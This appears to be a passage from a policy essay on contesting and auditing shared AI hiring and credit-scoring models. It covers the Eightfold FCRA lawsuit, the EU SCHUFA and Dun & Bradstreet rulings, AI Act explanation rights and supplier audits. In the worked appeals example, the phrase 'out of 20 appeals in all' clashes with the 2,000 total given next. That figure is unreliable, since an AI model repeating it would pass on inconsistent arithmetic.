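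Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) draws on Eightfold's own publications to describe how the company produces its "Match Score". A language model first compares the applicant's experience with the job description. The software then calculates features such as overlapping skills, whether the job is a natural next step, and how closely the applicant resembles successful employees and the hiring manager. A final model, trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs, combines these features into a score from 0 to 5 in half-point steps.

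The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers any company that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others, if those reports bear on matters such as character or personal characteristics and are used in deciding whether to hire them. If Match Scores are such reports, employers must tell applicants before obtaining one, get their permission, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. Eightfold would have to show applicants their information on request and investigate disputes. These duties would cover the first three steps of redress much better than current practice does.

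Eightfold says it is a software company and does not compile files on applicants from outside sources or sell reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The complaint says Eightfold's privacy policy allows it to use data from LinkedIn, GitHub and similar sites. The source of the data matters because software that only sorts an employer's own applications for that employer looks much less like a credit bureau. Another possible defense, according to National Law Review, is an exemption for information about a company's own dealings with a person. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the case has moved to federal court. Eightfold has asked the court to dismiss it.

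In 2024 the CFPB published guidance that supported the applicants' view. The agency said a developer could fall under the Act if it used data from other customers or public sources to generate scores, or collected people's data to train an algorithm that scores workers. Under that reading, the Act could cover most suppliers of learned hiring models, including Pymetrics, which trained its models partly on other people's game results. Built In reports that the agency withdrew the guidance in 2025. The Act itself did not change, so a court can still reach the same conclusion, but the applicants can no longer cite the guidance as the agency's current position.

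TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle the matter, rather than courts applying a decades-old law. The Act's wording supports the applicants, because it covers companies that "evaluate" information as well as those that collect it. The objection is stronger when applied to the Act's dispute process, which Congress designed for facts that somebody can check. An applicant could use it to correct a wrong job title, but if all the facts are right, nobody can look up whether a score of 2.5 should have been 3.5. A court that required an error to be readily verifiable, as the Tenth Circuit did in Robbin Ward's case, would probably reject a dispute over the score.

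Eightfold says that a Match Score depends on the job and is not a general rating of a candidate. Even a successful dispute might therefore change only one score. The applicant's scores for other jobs would stay the same unless Eightfold also corrected the information or the model behind all of them.

### What European law adds

The European Union's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. When such decisions are allowed, the person can usually ask for a human review and has a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. These rights would do little against a shared supplier if only the bank or employer at the end of the chain legally counted as making a decision.

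In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender generally can't explain the score and the bureau would not have to.

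The same reasoning could help applicants challenge the supplier of a hiring score, but they would have to show how heavily each employer relied on it. The score could count as a decision if an employer rejects everybody below a cutoff, but only as advice if recruiters read every application. The ruling is also less useful against developers further up the supply chain, because some never handle the applicant's data, as when a bank runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

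In February 2025 the court explained what information people can expect, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that assesses creditworthiness. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

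This kind of explanation suits learned behavior well because it describes what a model does without anyone having to interpret its internal workings. The applicant with a gap in her resume might learn that she would have scored 4 instead of 2.5 without the gap. She would then know what to object to, but not whether the model was wrong to mark her down or how many other people it had treated the same way.

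The EU's AI Act adds a right to have the deployer explain the role an AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies to seriously harmful decisions based on "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. But the credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so someone wrongly flagged by a fraud model may not be entitled to an explanation. The right also doesn't require anyone to correct the decision.

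Under the Act, this right starts on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that define and govern high-risk systems, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for hiring and credit. The proposal didn't change the start date of the right, but the right covers only systems that those rules classify as high-risk, so an applicant who invokes it before the later date could face an argument about whether it applies yet. American states are also moving toward disclosure. Colorado's new AI law, which centers on notice and disclosure, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*.

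### Whether appeals can reveal a pattern

Legal scholars have long worried that challenging automated decisions one at a time misses their common cause. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process*, published in 2008, described how programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits software. Each wrong rule affected everyone the software applied it to. Citron proposed that such systems keep audit trails recording the facts and rules behind each decision, so that people could challenge the decisions. An official in Colorado could check a rule in the software against the law, but a learned model may have no written rule to check.

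In their 2021 article *The Right to Contest AI*, Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people should have an individual right to challenge AI decisions, in addition to regulation of whole systems. They distinguish rights that only guarantee a procedure from those that also set a standard for the outcome. This distinction matters for a shared model because an employer could give every rejected applicant a hearing and still uphold every rejection if nothing defines what counts as a mistake by the model.

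A made-up example shows why separate appeals are unlikely to reveal the problem. Suppose 100 employers use the same model and each rejects 1,000 applicants. Of these 100,000 rejections, 900 were wrong, and all 900 were of applicants who had stopped work to care for a child. The other 99,100 rejections were correct, and 1% of them were of applicants with the same history. Suppose also that 2% of all rejected applicants appeal.

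The wrongful rejections lead to 18 appeals, and carers rejected for good reasons make about 20 more. Spread across 100 employers, these 38 appeals average fewer than one per employer, out of 20 appeals in all, so no employer has reason to suspect a pattern. Somebody who saw all 2,000 appeals could notice that carers had made nearly twice as many as expected. If the supplier's records identify carers, they would show the problem more clearly still, with about 1,900 rejected carers where the supplier might expect 1,000.

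Researchers face the same obstacle as the employers in this example unless a supplier gives them access to its records, as Pymetrics did. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to create more ways for independent researchers to get such access. Appeals are still useful for correcting wrong facts and for people with unusual circumstances, and they can give an investigator a first clue.

### Auditing the supplier

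Auditors can look for people or groups whom a supplier's model fails across all its customers, but they need to examine outcomes as well as code. In a study that Pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact in the results of real applicants. A model can meet a constraint on its training data and still produce a disparity among the people who actually apply.

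Incident reporting could provide the last step of redress. An employer that finds a model has misjudged somebody would report the case and the model's version to the supplier and a regulator. The supplier would look for similar cases and tell its other customers, which could then reopen their decisions. The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but an arbitrary mistake that breaks no such law might not count. Employers may also hesitate to report mistakes if rejected applicants could use the reports to sue them.

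The cost of auditing is a reasonable objection, especially where customers configure the software themselves. Workday has more than 11,500 customers, and an auditor could not test every combination of settings. Auditing the shared parts once would still be cheaper than having each customer audit them. But a large supplier can spread a fixed cost over far more sales, so an expensive audit could drive small suppliers out of the market and leave employers relying on even fewer models.

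Suppliers also worry about revealing trade secrets. The Court of Justice's solution is to have them disclose the information to a regulator or court, which decides what to pass on. This could work for audits too. Pymetrics accepted a similar compromise when it let researchers publish their results without its confidential information. Legal privilege is harder to get around, but lawmakers could require a separate test for the regulator. Companies could still seek confidential legal advice about their own tests.

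Applicants might also exploit what an audit reveals. They can already exploit weaknesses in scoring to some extent. Privacy International found that generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones, even when the AI-written CVs left out obvious information. Publishing that weakness would help applicants in the short run but also put pressure on the supplier to fix it. Fraud checks need more caution, because a criminal who learns which payments trigger an alert can avoid them. An auditor could give the regulator the full results and publish only how often the system wrongly flags honest people, which would help fraudsters very little.
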